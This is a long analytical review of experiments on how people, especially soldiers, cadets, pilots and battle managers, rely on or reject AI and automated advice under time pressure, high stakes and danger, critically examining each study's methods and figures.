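In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They said whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. The system improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. Its wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy at every viewing time. Even with the system's help, participants were on average less accurate than the system alone.

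An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. They suspected that the faces had been too easy and switched to a harder set. Each participant also saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment is better evidence of how time pressure affects the use of good advice than of how it affects resistance to bad advice. Relying more on the system after a two-second look may be reasonable rather than biased, since people with weaker evidence of their own should give more weight to a system that is usually right.

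Experts also rely more on AI when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions. Half of the estimates in each session had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction.

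The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 39 cases, too few to detect a modest change in frequency. Some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, since experts who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks do not always give the same answer. Experts gave the AI's predictions more weight when they had less time, and those with more professional experience relied on them less.

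Other experiments have found less reliance under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, suggests that hurried people may keep whichever answer came first. In one earlier experiment it cites, people who got a recommendation at the start were less likely to depart from it under time pressure. In another, people decided for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and were more likely to adopt it when they had more time.

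The face-matching participants also answered before they saw any advice, yet they relied on it more when they had less time to view the faces. The results may differ because Hua and colleagues limited how long people could see the faces but not how long they could think about their answers. In an operations room, an operator who gets only a glimpse of a track because of jamming could therefore rely more on the software's label. If a missile is due in 20 seconds, the same operator could instead keep to a judgement already made.

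Another experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* found that people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision rather than after. Designers of a missile-warning display might accept some extra anchoring in exchange for faster responses, especially if the system is much more accurate than the crew.

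### Higher stakes

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants whose decisions had higher stakes deliberated for longer and tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although the difference was not statistically significant. This tendency runs against the theory that responsibility makes people reluctant to delegate, which predicts that they will reject more advice when more depends on the decision. Longer deliberation did not reliably mean that participants checked the AI's advice more effectively. It generally went with rejecting more advice, both good and bad, but this pattern appeared to weaken when the stakes were high.

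Dzindolet and colleagues expected severe penalties to make people try harder and rely less on automation. They mention interviews with Gulf War soldiers who turned off their automated systems, and speculate that over-reliance "may not exist at all" among people so highly motivated. But they expected fatigue and extra tasks to increase reliance, and a soldier under attack may be frightened, tired and overloaded at the same time. An experiment that changes only one of these conditions cannot show which effect prevails when they occur together.

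Experimenters cannot put participants in mortal danger, although some have staged fire alarms. Their experiments are also usually short. The face-matching experiment took 22 minutes on average, and Skitka's 80 students spent a little over an hour on their trials. A missile crew may have used the same system for years and be in its third night of alerts when it has to make a decision.

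## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and military pilots

Most laboratory experiments test students or online volunteers. Soldiers may treat a machine's advice differently because, unlike most of those participants, they practise identifying targets, work under rules about when they may fire, and can expect to use AI decision-support systems in their jobs. Several research groups have tested cadets, serving personnel or pilots on military tasks. The tests did not put them in danger, which helps to separate the effect of being a soldier from the effect of being in combat.

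### Cadets and civilians on the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. In May 2025, the researchers gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. As before, participants could usually revise their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

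To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
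| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice, but about one in 12 wrong recommendations still misled them. The third row is the better guide to this risk because it excludes rounds in which the advice was right.

The last row does not reliably support Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it, and the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and in 229 of those the cadet kept the same answer.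 The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft, so in most of these rounds their first answer would already have been right and needed no change.

We can make a rough correction by assuming that participants' first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice. On that assumption, correct advice contradicted cadets about 60 times and civilians about 380 times. The cadets then switched to the right answer about half the time, and the civilians about a fifth of the time. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, cadets abandoned their answer about 10% of the time and civilians about 35%. These estimates are uncertain, because the test pictures were harder than the practice ones and the cadets' numbers are small. But the cadets may well have been better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

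It is less clear why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making helps, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more. Yet in the statistical model of rounds with wrong advice, being a cadet was the only factor that predicted who made errors; AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex did not.

Differences in skill at the task may explain much of the difference. The civilians' practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing, which suggests that many of them never learned to tell the aircraft apart, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill and a poor measure of later effort.

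Cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained as when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The matched civilians did not respond significantly to either distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust, which it often would be outside the experiment. In the experiment, though, advice was equally likely to be right or wrong whatever the description. Officers who respond to test results as the cadets did could be badly misled if an enemy learns to fool the system after it has passed its tests.

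The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but the spread of chatbots could still have changed how people treat AI advice. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus of 0.1% of the points for a course. Nobody was harmed when a cadet mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The survey also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

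### Approving a strike

Each aircraft picture had a right answer, but an officer who approves an air strike also has to judge whether the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested such decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. The project's web page at the University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI system or human analysts.

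*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

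The result fits the theory that people are reluctant to delegate grave decisions to a machine. It also challenges the assumption, common among legal and ethical scholars and criticised by Shereshevsky, that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. But press reports of hasty approvals in Gaza concern officers fighting a war rather than taking part in an experiment. People may decide differently when they know that researchers are studying them, as a commenter noted on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

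Comparing approval rates for human and AI recommendations also does not show whether participants approved too many strikes overall. Suppose only half of the proposed strikes are justified, and participants approve 80% of those recommended by human officers and 70% of those recommended by the AI. They show algorithm aversion, but they still approve too many of the AI's recommendations. To show that participants relied on the AI too little, the researchers would need an independent standard for which strikes were justified, and people can reasonably disagree about how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

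The same problem affects the result about explanations. *Black Box Warfare* reports that "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. According to another commenter's summary on Schneier on Security, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to the strike scenarios. If the extra data appeared only in that experiment, differences between the two groups of participants could also have contributed to the change.

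More acceptance would be an improvement only if it applied mainly to good recommendations. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 strikes, 80 of them justified, and officers approve 50 without being able to tell which are justified. On average, they approve 40 justified strikes and 10 unjustified ones. More information then raises the number of approvals to 60. If the information helps officers spot errors, they might approve 58 justified strikes and 2 unjustified ones. If it only reassures them, they will approve about 48 justified strikes and 12 unjustified ones. Algorithm aversion falls by the same amount in both cases, but more people die in unjustified strikes in the second.

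There is some reason to expect only reassurance, because agreement between the two assessments provided nothing more in Mishra and colleagues' car-pricing experiment. Kahn and colleagues also note research in which simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. Source data could work better than either, because an officer can compare it with the recommendation. An experimenter could test this by planting errors that the source data reveals, such as a photograph taken before the target moved, and counting how many participants catch them.

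According to the same commenter's summary, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Vengefulness is more common in an army at war than among students, and it could make an officer accept a weak recommendation from any source.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Pilots sometimes receive conflicting information from a colleague and a machine, and have to choose between them. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, put 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots or navigators in this position. The operational group had an average age of 38, compared with 24 for the students, and had real experience of close air support (attacking ground targets near friendly troops).

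In each of 64 trials, participants saw a description of a target and two satellite images of different places, both of which matched it. One image came from a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. The screen showed a reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% for each source. Participants had five seconds to choose an image. The researchers had balanced the pairs so that neither image was more likely to be chosen, so participants had little basis for choosing except the source and its stated reliability.

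When the controller was more reliable, the students chose him 76% of the time and the experienced crew 89%. When the AI was more reliable, the students chose it 63% of the time and the experienced crew 72%. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the controller. The experienced crew had the stronger preference, choosing him 71% of the time.

Preferring the controller does no harm when the controller and the AI are equally reliable, but it leads to worse choices when the AI is more reliable. The experienced crew still chose the controller in 28% of trials in which the AI was better, whereas they chose the AI in only 11% of trials in which the controller was better. A larger advantage in reliability made participants more likely to choose the AI, but the size of the controller's advantage made no significant difference.

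The experienced crew followed the more reliable source more consistently than the students did, and preferred the human more strongly when reliability gave no reason to choose either source. Experience seems to account for both differences, although age could explain some of this, since the groups were 14 years apart on average. Familiarity could too, because a pilot who has worked with controllers knows how they train and what they can see, but has probably never worked with a drone like the one in the experiment.

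Marchand and colleagues had expected the opposite preference, partly because of earlier experiments in which participants chose a route for a military convoy with conflicting help from a person and an automated tool. In the first, published by Lyons and Stokes in 2012, the 40 participants came from an air base and averaged 36 years old. They chose the automated aid more often as the risk rose. Pearson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2016 with 126 students, who averaged 19, and found no significant difference in how often they chose the human and automated aids.

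The convoy results are weak evidence of a difference between soldiers and civilians. Only 40% of the air-base participants, about 16 people, belonged to the military, and the groups took part in separate experiments and also differed in age. In the convoy experiments, a bad route exposed the participant's own side to attack, whereas the risk in *Black Box Warfare* was that a bad strike would kill civilians. Soldiers might want every available machine when their own convoy is at risk but still hesitate to let one decide whom to bomb.

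### Labels on a gunner's screen

Vision software draws a labelled box around an object on a screen, but the operator can still see the object and judge it independently. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether such labels change decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from a shelter to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

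Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the colleagues. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in some clips and a gun or a phone in others. Cadets clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end. Of the 24 scenarios, eight had correct labels, eight had wrong ones and eight had none.

The labels made no significant difference to the share of correct decisions. After testing 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have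 led some to ignore them all. People may also prefer to rely on what they see for themselves rather than on labels from an unfamiliar machine.

However, the cadets' own visual judgments were often wrong. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets shot the person carrying it. The published model implies that when a stranger in military clothing carried the camera in clear footage, cadets correctly held fire only about a third of the time, whether the label was right or wrong.

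Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that in clear footage, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Interpreted this way, the figures are incompatible with the camera result. They fit it well if they instead mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, almost a third of the shots were at people without a weapon, and the cadets were too quick to fire rather than too slow.

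Cadets could have avoided some of these errors by heeding correct labels. But labels were right only half the time, so a cadet who obeyed them all would have done no better than chance. When a label contradicted a cadet's own impression, the most useful response would have been to look again before shooting. Nothing in the results suggests that labels made cadets look again, but the experiment with blurred footage was small, with 27 cadets making only 162 decisions about the rifle and camera clips. They did worse on these clips when there was no label, and the difference just missed statistical significance, so a larger experiment might find an effect.

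The cadets were also early in their careers. Only four of the 81 reported combat experience, while 68 had played computer games that involved shooting.

### Army aviators under heavy workload

Operators often have to decide whether to rely on automation while doing other work. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of roughly five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, monitor systems, handle communications and manage resources at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was about 90% accurate in half the trials and 70% accurate in the others.

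How much the aviators used the automation was not significantly related to their general tendency to trust technology or to their trust in this automation, which they rated after each trial. The type of task mattered much more. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload, as theories based on limited attention predict.

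The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that US service members' trust in AI-enabled systems depends on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Surveys like this one may predict which systems soldiers would support buying, but they may be much less useful for predicting when a busy pilot will switch one on.

Scores rose by about one point for each 10% increase in the use of automation, but the aviators did not report a lower workload when they used it more. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it worked. Monitoring would have protected them against its errors, but it also means that adding automation may not reduce pilots' mental workload as designers intend.

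How much the aviators used the automation did not differ significantly between 90% and 70% accuracy. They may have failed to adjust to a less reliable machine, or the less accurate automation may still have been worth using when four tasks competed for their attention. They also might not have noticed the difference within five minutes, because the researchers lowered accuracy by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how closely it controlled each task. With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of either accuracy or trust.

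### What being a soldier changes in safe conditions

Military background appears to make people more resistant to bad advice on a task they have learned, but it does not make them consistently more or less willing to use machines. The evidence for this resistance comes mainly from West Point, because the Australian and US Army experiments had no civilian group and the French one compared two groups of military aircrew.

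Whether participants could check the advice may explain why the experiments' results differ. West Point cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, and they treated human and AI advice similarly. The French aircrew had no good way to tell which image was right, and they favoured the human. The Israeli participants also favoured human advice, until they received more of the information behind the advice. Soldiers may therefore be more averse to accepting a machine's advice without being able to check it than to using machines in general. The experiments differ in many other ways, so testing this idea would require giving the same soldiers the same task with and without a way to check the advice.

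The preference for human advice may also depend on who the human is. Controllers and intelligence officers belong to the same organisation as the person they advise, and they can answer for their mistakes. If this matters, the way civilians respond to advice from an anonymous "analyst" is a poor guide to how soldiers respond to advice from colleagues. The preference could weaken as AI systems become ordinary equipment, since familiarity apparently made the pilots in Lee and See's review more willing than students to use automation.

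Participants who are in no danger probably underestimate the risks of caution. Refusing to approve a strike in a survey exposes nobody to attack, but in combat the target might be a rocket crew about to fire. The Israeli participants could be less reluctant to approve strikes if refusing seemed as dangerous as approving. The Australian cadets, by contrast, shot too readily even though nobody was shooting at them, and fear could make that error more common.

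Orders could also override any caution a soldier has when using an AI system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than from the operator's automation bias. They suggest studying this through experiments with teams. In the experiments described here, participants made their own decisions, with no commander pressing them to approve more targets or decide faster.

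## Military exercises and staged emergencies

The soldiers and pilots in those experiments sat safely at screens and mostly decided alone. Exercises and staged emergencies add some of the missing pressure, such as smoke, alarms and the need for a crew to agree on a plan before a deadline. The organisers still control what happens, and they often know the right answer, which investigators of a real battle or fire may never learn.

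### A robot in a smoky hallway

In 2016, Robinette, Li and colleagues described staging a fire without warning the participants, in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them that it had broken down.

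Each volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in a conference room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit by red LEDs, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

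In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half of them had watched it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller trials of different kinds of failure. Of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World. The five who didn't follow it were therefore all in the smaller trials. Georgia Tech reported that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

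Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot go wrong. Even if all 13 followed it, the true share of people who would refuse could be as high as about 21% (with 95% confidence).

It is also unclear whether most of these people did anything wrong. The robot pointed them to a real exit, and only the volunteers who went towards the dark room clearly followed bad advice. The rest had seen the robot fail to find a conference room, which is some evidence about how well it navigated but not much about whether a fire-safety robot could locate the exits. Someone unfamiliar with the building might reasonably have assumed that somebody had programmed in the exits separately.

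The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. It also had authority because it belonged to the people running the study. A volunteer who suspected the smoke was part of the experiment might have followed the robot simply to cooperate.

### Why the virtual robot lost its followers

Members of the same group had already built virtual evacuations. For an early study, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard put 15 volunteers through seven scenarios each in a three-dimensional simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) then ran two larger online experiments, with 106 and 129 participants, for *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*.

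Participants had to find the way out of a maze that looked like an office building. Before they started, they chose whether to have a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One kind of bad robot wandered and took 90 seconds, and another went straight to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants then chose again before entering a second maze. The researchers created time pressure with either a cash bonus for getting out quickly or a simulated risk of not surviving.

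When the robot performed poorly, self-reported trust fell by 53%. Participants' stated trust in the robot correlated with their choosing to use it, at about 0.75. So a single bad experience deterred many people from using the virtual robot, but apparently nobody in the smoky hallway.

The gap between the experiments has several possible explanations, and the most obvious is danger. Smoke and a real alarm are more frightening than a line of text about survival, and a person who is afraid may follow the nearest guidance without considering how reliable it has been. Physical presence might also matter, since a machine standing in a doorway with its arms out is harder to ignore than a picture of one. The experiments also differed in at least three other ways, which could explain much of the gap without fear.

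The robot in the maze had failed at the same task it was about to repeat, while the physical robot in the building had failed at a different task, escorting someone to a meeting. When the robot in the building made obvious mistakes during the evacuation itself, some people stopped following it, roughly as the maze results would predict.

The form of the choice also differed. Online participants were asked directly whether they wanted the robot, and they had time to remember how badly the last round had gone. People in the hallway were not asked, and the robot was already there and pointing, so following it was the default. The theory that defaults matter more than trust predicts more reliance in that situation.

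The alternatives to following the robot also differed. Participants who refused the virtual robot had to search the maze alone, which they had practised. People in the building knew they could leave the way they had come in, but that hallway was now full of smoke.

The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the physical experiment without smoke, or by having the robot fail at an evacuation drill before the alarm. The virtual results also apply only to failures that people notice. In pilot studies, the researchers tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. They dropped that version because it took too long, but it may be as interesting as the versions they kept as evidence about over-reliance.

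A later simulation, reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), added animated characters who walked one way while the robot pointed another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. In a real fire, a persuasive explanation would help if the robot was right and the crowd was wrong, but would do harm if the reverse was true.

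Evacuees are not operators. Robinette and colleagues point out that evacuees cannot take control of the robot and have to choose between its instructions and their own intuition. By contrast, a missile crew can change modes, ask for another source or call a colleague.

### The Air Force's battle-management experiments

Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and decide which weapon to send against which target. Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI tools for them in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each event lasts about two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Software teams write or adapt their tools during the event, often sitting next to the people who will use them.

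| Event | What the software recommended | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Possible actions towards a unit or other "entity", such as striking or refuelling it | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | A ranked list of weapons for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Errors on a par with human errors |
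| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | Under 1 minute, against 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identification, weapon matching and courses of action, in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one officer | Analysis still under way when the Air Force announced the event |

In DASH 1, a mixed staff of Americans and Canadians worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that they dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions with the tools. Some of the improvement could come from practice, since the staff used AI only in the second scenario. The usual way to control for this is to give half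 the crews the software first.

DASH 2 was closer to a controlled trial. Six companies and one military team watched battle managers work unaided, built their tools, and improved them after 45-minute test runs. At the end, human-only teams competed with teams that had the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the organisers measured the speed, quantity and quality of decisions, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

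The published speeds are hard to reconcile. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on that team, said the machines produced ten options in eight seconds while unaided crews produced three in 16 minutes, which would make the machines 120 times faster. One of the battle managers recalled that the unaided process took about ten minutes. The officials may have been timing different stages, such as the software producing a list and a crew settling on a choice.

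That distinction matters for reliance because generating options faster doesn't make checking them faster. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 options per problem, with three minutes to consider them all. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be unusable. The tools ranked their options, so an operator could look only at the top few. It would then be most useful to know how often those were wrong and how often the operator noticed, but the Air Force's announcements give only overall error rates.

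Claude said that the extra options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said the software could overlook cloud over a target when suggesting a weapon with an infrared sensor. An experienced battle manager should catch that mistake. But DASH 2 also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the participants, told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He thought this was a reason to want the software, since it suggested options he would not have thought of. It is also a reason for some worry, because he was least able to check those suggestions.

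#### A planning contest between people and software

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British personnel planned air strikes, moved aircraft from damaged bases and protected a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were "viable and tactically valid". Software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

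Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour. Most participants knew air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They had to use unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company whose software scored 97% had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its program could use them.

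The test therefore partly measured how well a newcomer can memorise 20 pages. That makes it a fair test of some emergencies, when a crew has to use an unfamiliar system with a reference manual open, but a poor test of a crew doing the job it trained for. A trained crew would presumably have scored higher than the human score of 48%.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and human performance in general. If the Air Force had reported only its best human team, the gap would have been smaller, though nobody outside the Air Force can say by how much. An assessor can also approve a course of action that would not work. The simulation could not fully model the weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

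These results show little about how people relied on the software. The 97% figure is for the machine's plans and the 48% figure is for people's plans, but a commander needs to know how good the plans are after a person has accepted, rejected or changed the machine's suggestions. If a tool is right 97% of the time, even a careful operator can raise that rate by at most three percentage points, while a careless or overconfident one can lower it far more by changing good plans.

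First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that she was sceptical at first but came to see the output as "about 80% solutions" that she could build on, which sounds like a sensible way to use a draft. Henley reports that operators' trust rose steadily during the event, which is good only if it stopped at about the right level. To check that, the organisers would have had to make the software worse at some point and watch how the operators responded.

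#### Combining tools, and marking the results

In May 2026, at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool built by different companies. The first identified what was in the battlespace, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the third turned the matches into courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now finish five or six in that time.

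Linking tools can also compound mistakes. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Early errors are the hardest for a supervisor to catch, because a plan for attacking a misidentified vehicle can be sound in every other respect.

Ohlund has also described a shift from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes some final decisions. Under the usual definition that person is still in the loop, since nothing happens without approval. But his usage does reflect that the person no longer does most of the thinking that leads up to the decision.

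The Air Force did the scoring throughout. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which veteran operators from the host unit wrote the scenarios. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each run in real time and showed the results to companies and crews. The Air Force therefore sets the problems, marks the answers and announces the results for technology it wants. One practical reason is that few outsiders are qualified to judge a plan for jamming a radar. Still, the scores would be more credible if outside assessors marked the plans without knowing which ones came from a machine.

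### Twenty people and two thousand

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that can deploy quickly anywhere in the world, began an exercise called Scarlet Dragon as a tabletop game in its basement. John Cogbill, a general in the corps quoted by MeriTalk (2024), said the first aim was to collect surveillance data over a broad area, use machine learning to pick out possible targets, and send them digitally to a unit that could fire on them. The corps does this with the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets.

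CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* treats the Scarlet Dragon exercises as a case study in software development, in which soldiers tried out tools and commercial companies changed them along the way. The exercise now takes place three times a year. According to the Department of War, an artillery brigade in a recent round practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

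According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, units such as the corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the US invasion of Iraq. They did so with only 20 people, while the cell had needed more than 2,000. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET's description of the Iraq cell as "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history".

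Even a tenfold saving in staff would change how armies work, and a hundredfold saving would be extraordinary. But the comparison covers only output per person. It doesn't measure how many targets the software identified correctly, how many bad targets the 20 people caught, or how many civilians would have been nearby.

The two groups also had somewhat different jobs. The cell in Iraq worked during a war, with real aircraft and weather and an enemy who was hiding, while a corps preparing for an exercise can choose the day and check its connections beforehand. The totals may cover different kinds of work, too. A like-for-like count would include at least some of the people who build and maintain Maven and label the images that train it.

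AI can't account for all of whatever saving remains, because networks, sensors and data storage also improved enormously in the two decades after the invasion. A better test would compare two modern headquarters using Maven, one with its AI functions switched on and the other with them switched off.

The corps also has a target for speed, and CSET describes the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks. If two people had to check every decision, each would have 36 seconds. That might be plenty to confirm a tank in an open field but far too little to work out who is inside a house. Because these figures are averages, it would be useful to know whether crews in the exercises slowed down for the hard cases.

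Exercises are a good place to test how well crews judge an AI system's recommendations. The organisers place many of the targets themselves, so they know which are real. They could plant a few errors and record how often the crew accepted or rejected both correct and incorrect recommendations. This would provide more information about how 20 people perform with Maven than the headcount does. Their judgement already matters in combat. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war in Iran.

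### Loss, surprise, enemies and fatigue

Battle managers in the Las Vegas exercise could approve a bad plan without anyone dying. Ohlund's team tried to make them feel rushed, and probably succeeded, but feeling rushed is different from being responsible for a death or fearing one's own. Tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, give some indication of how personal danger can affect operators. The War Zone reports that at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. One pilot is very weak evidence, but he rejected the machine's help, unlike the people in the smoky hallway, and he had both the training to fly without it and a switch to turn it off.

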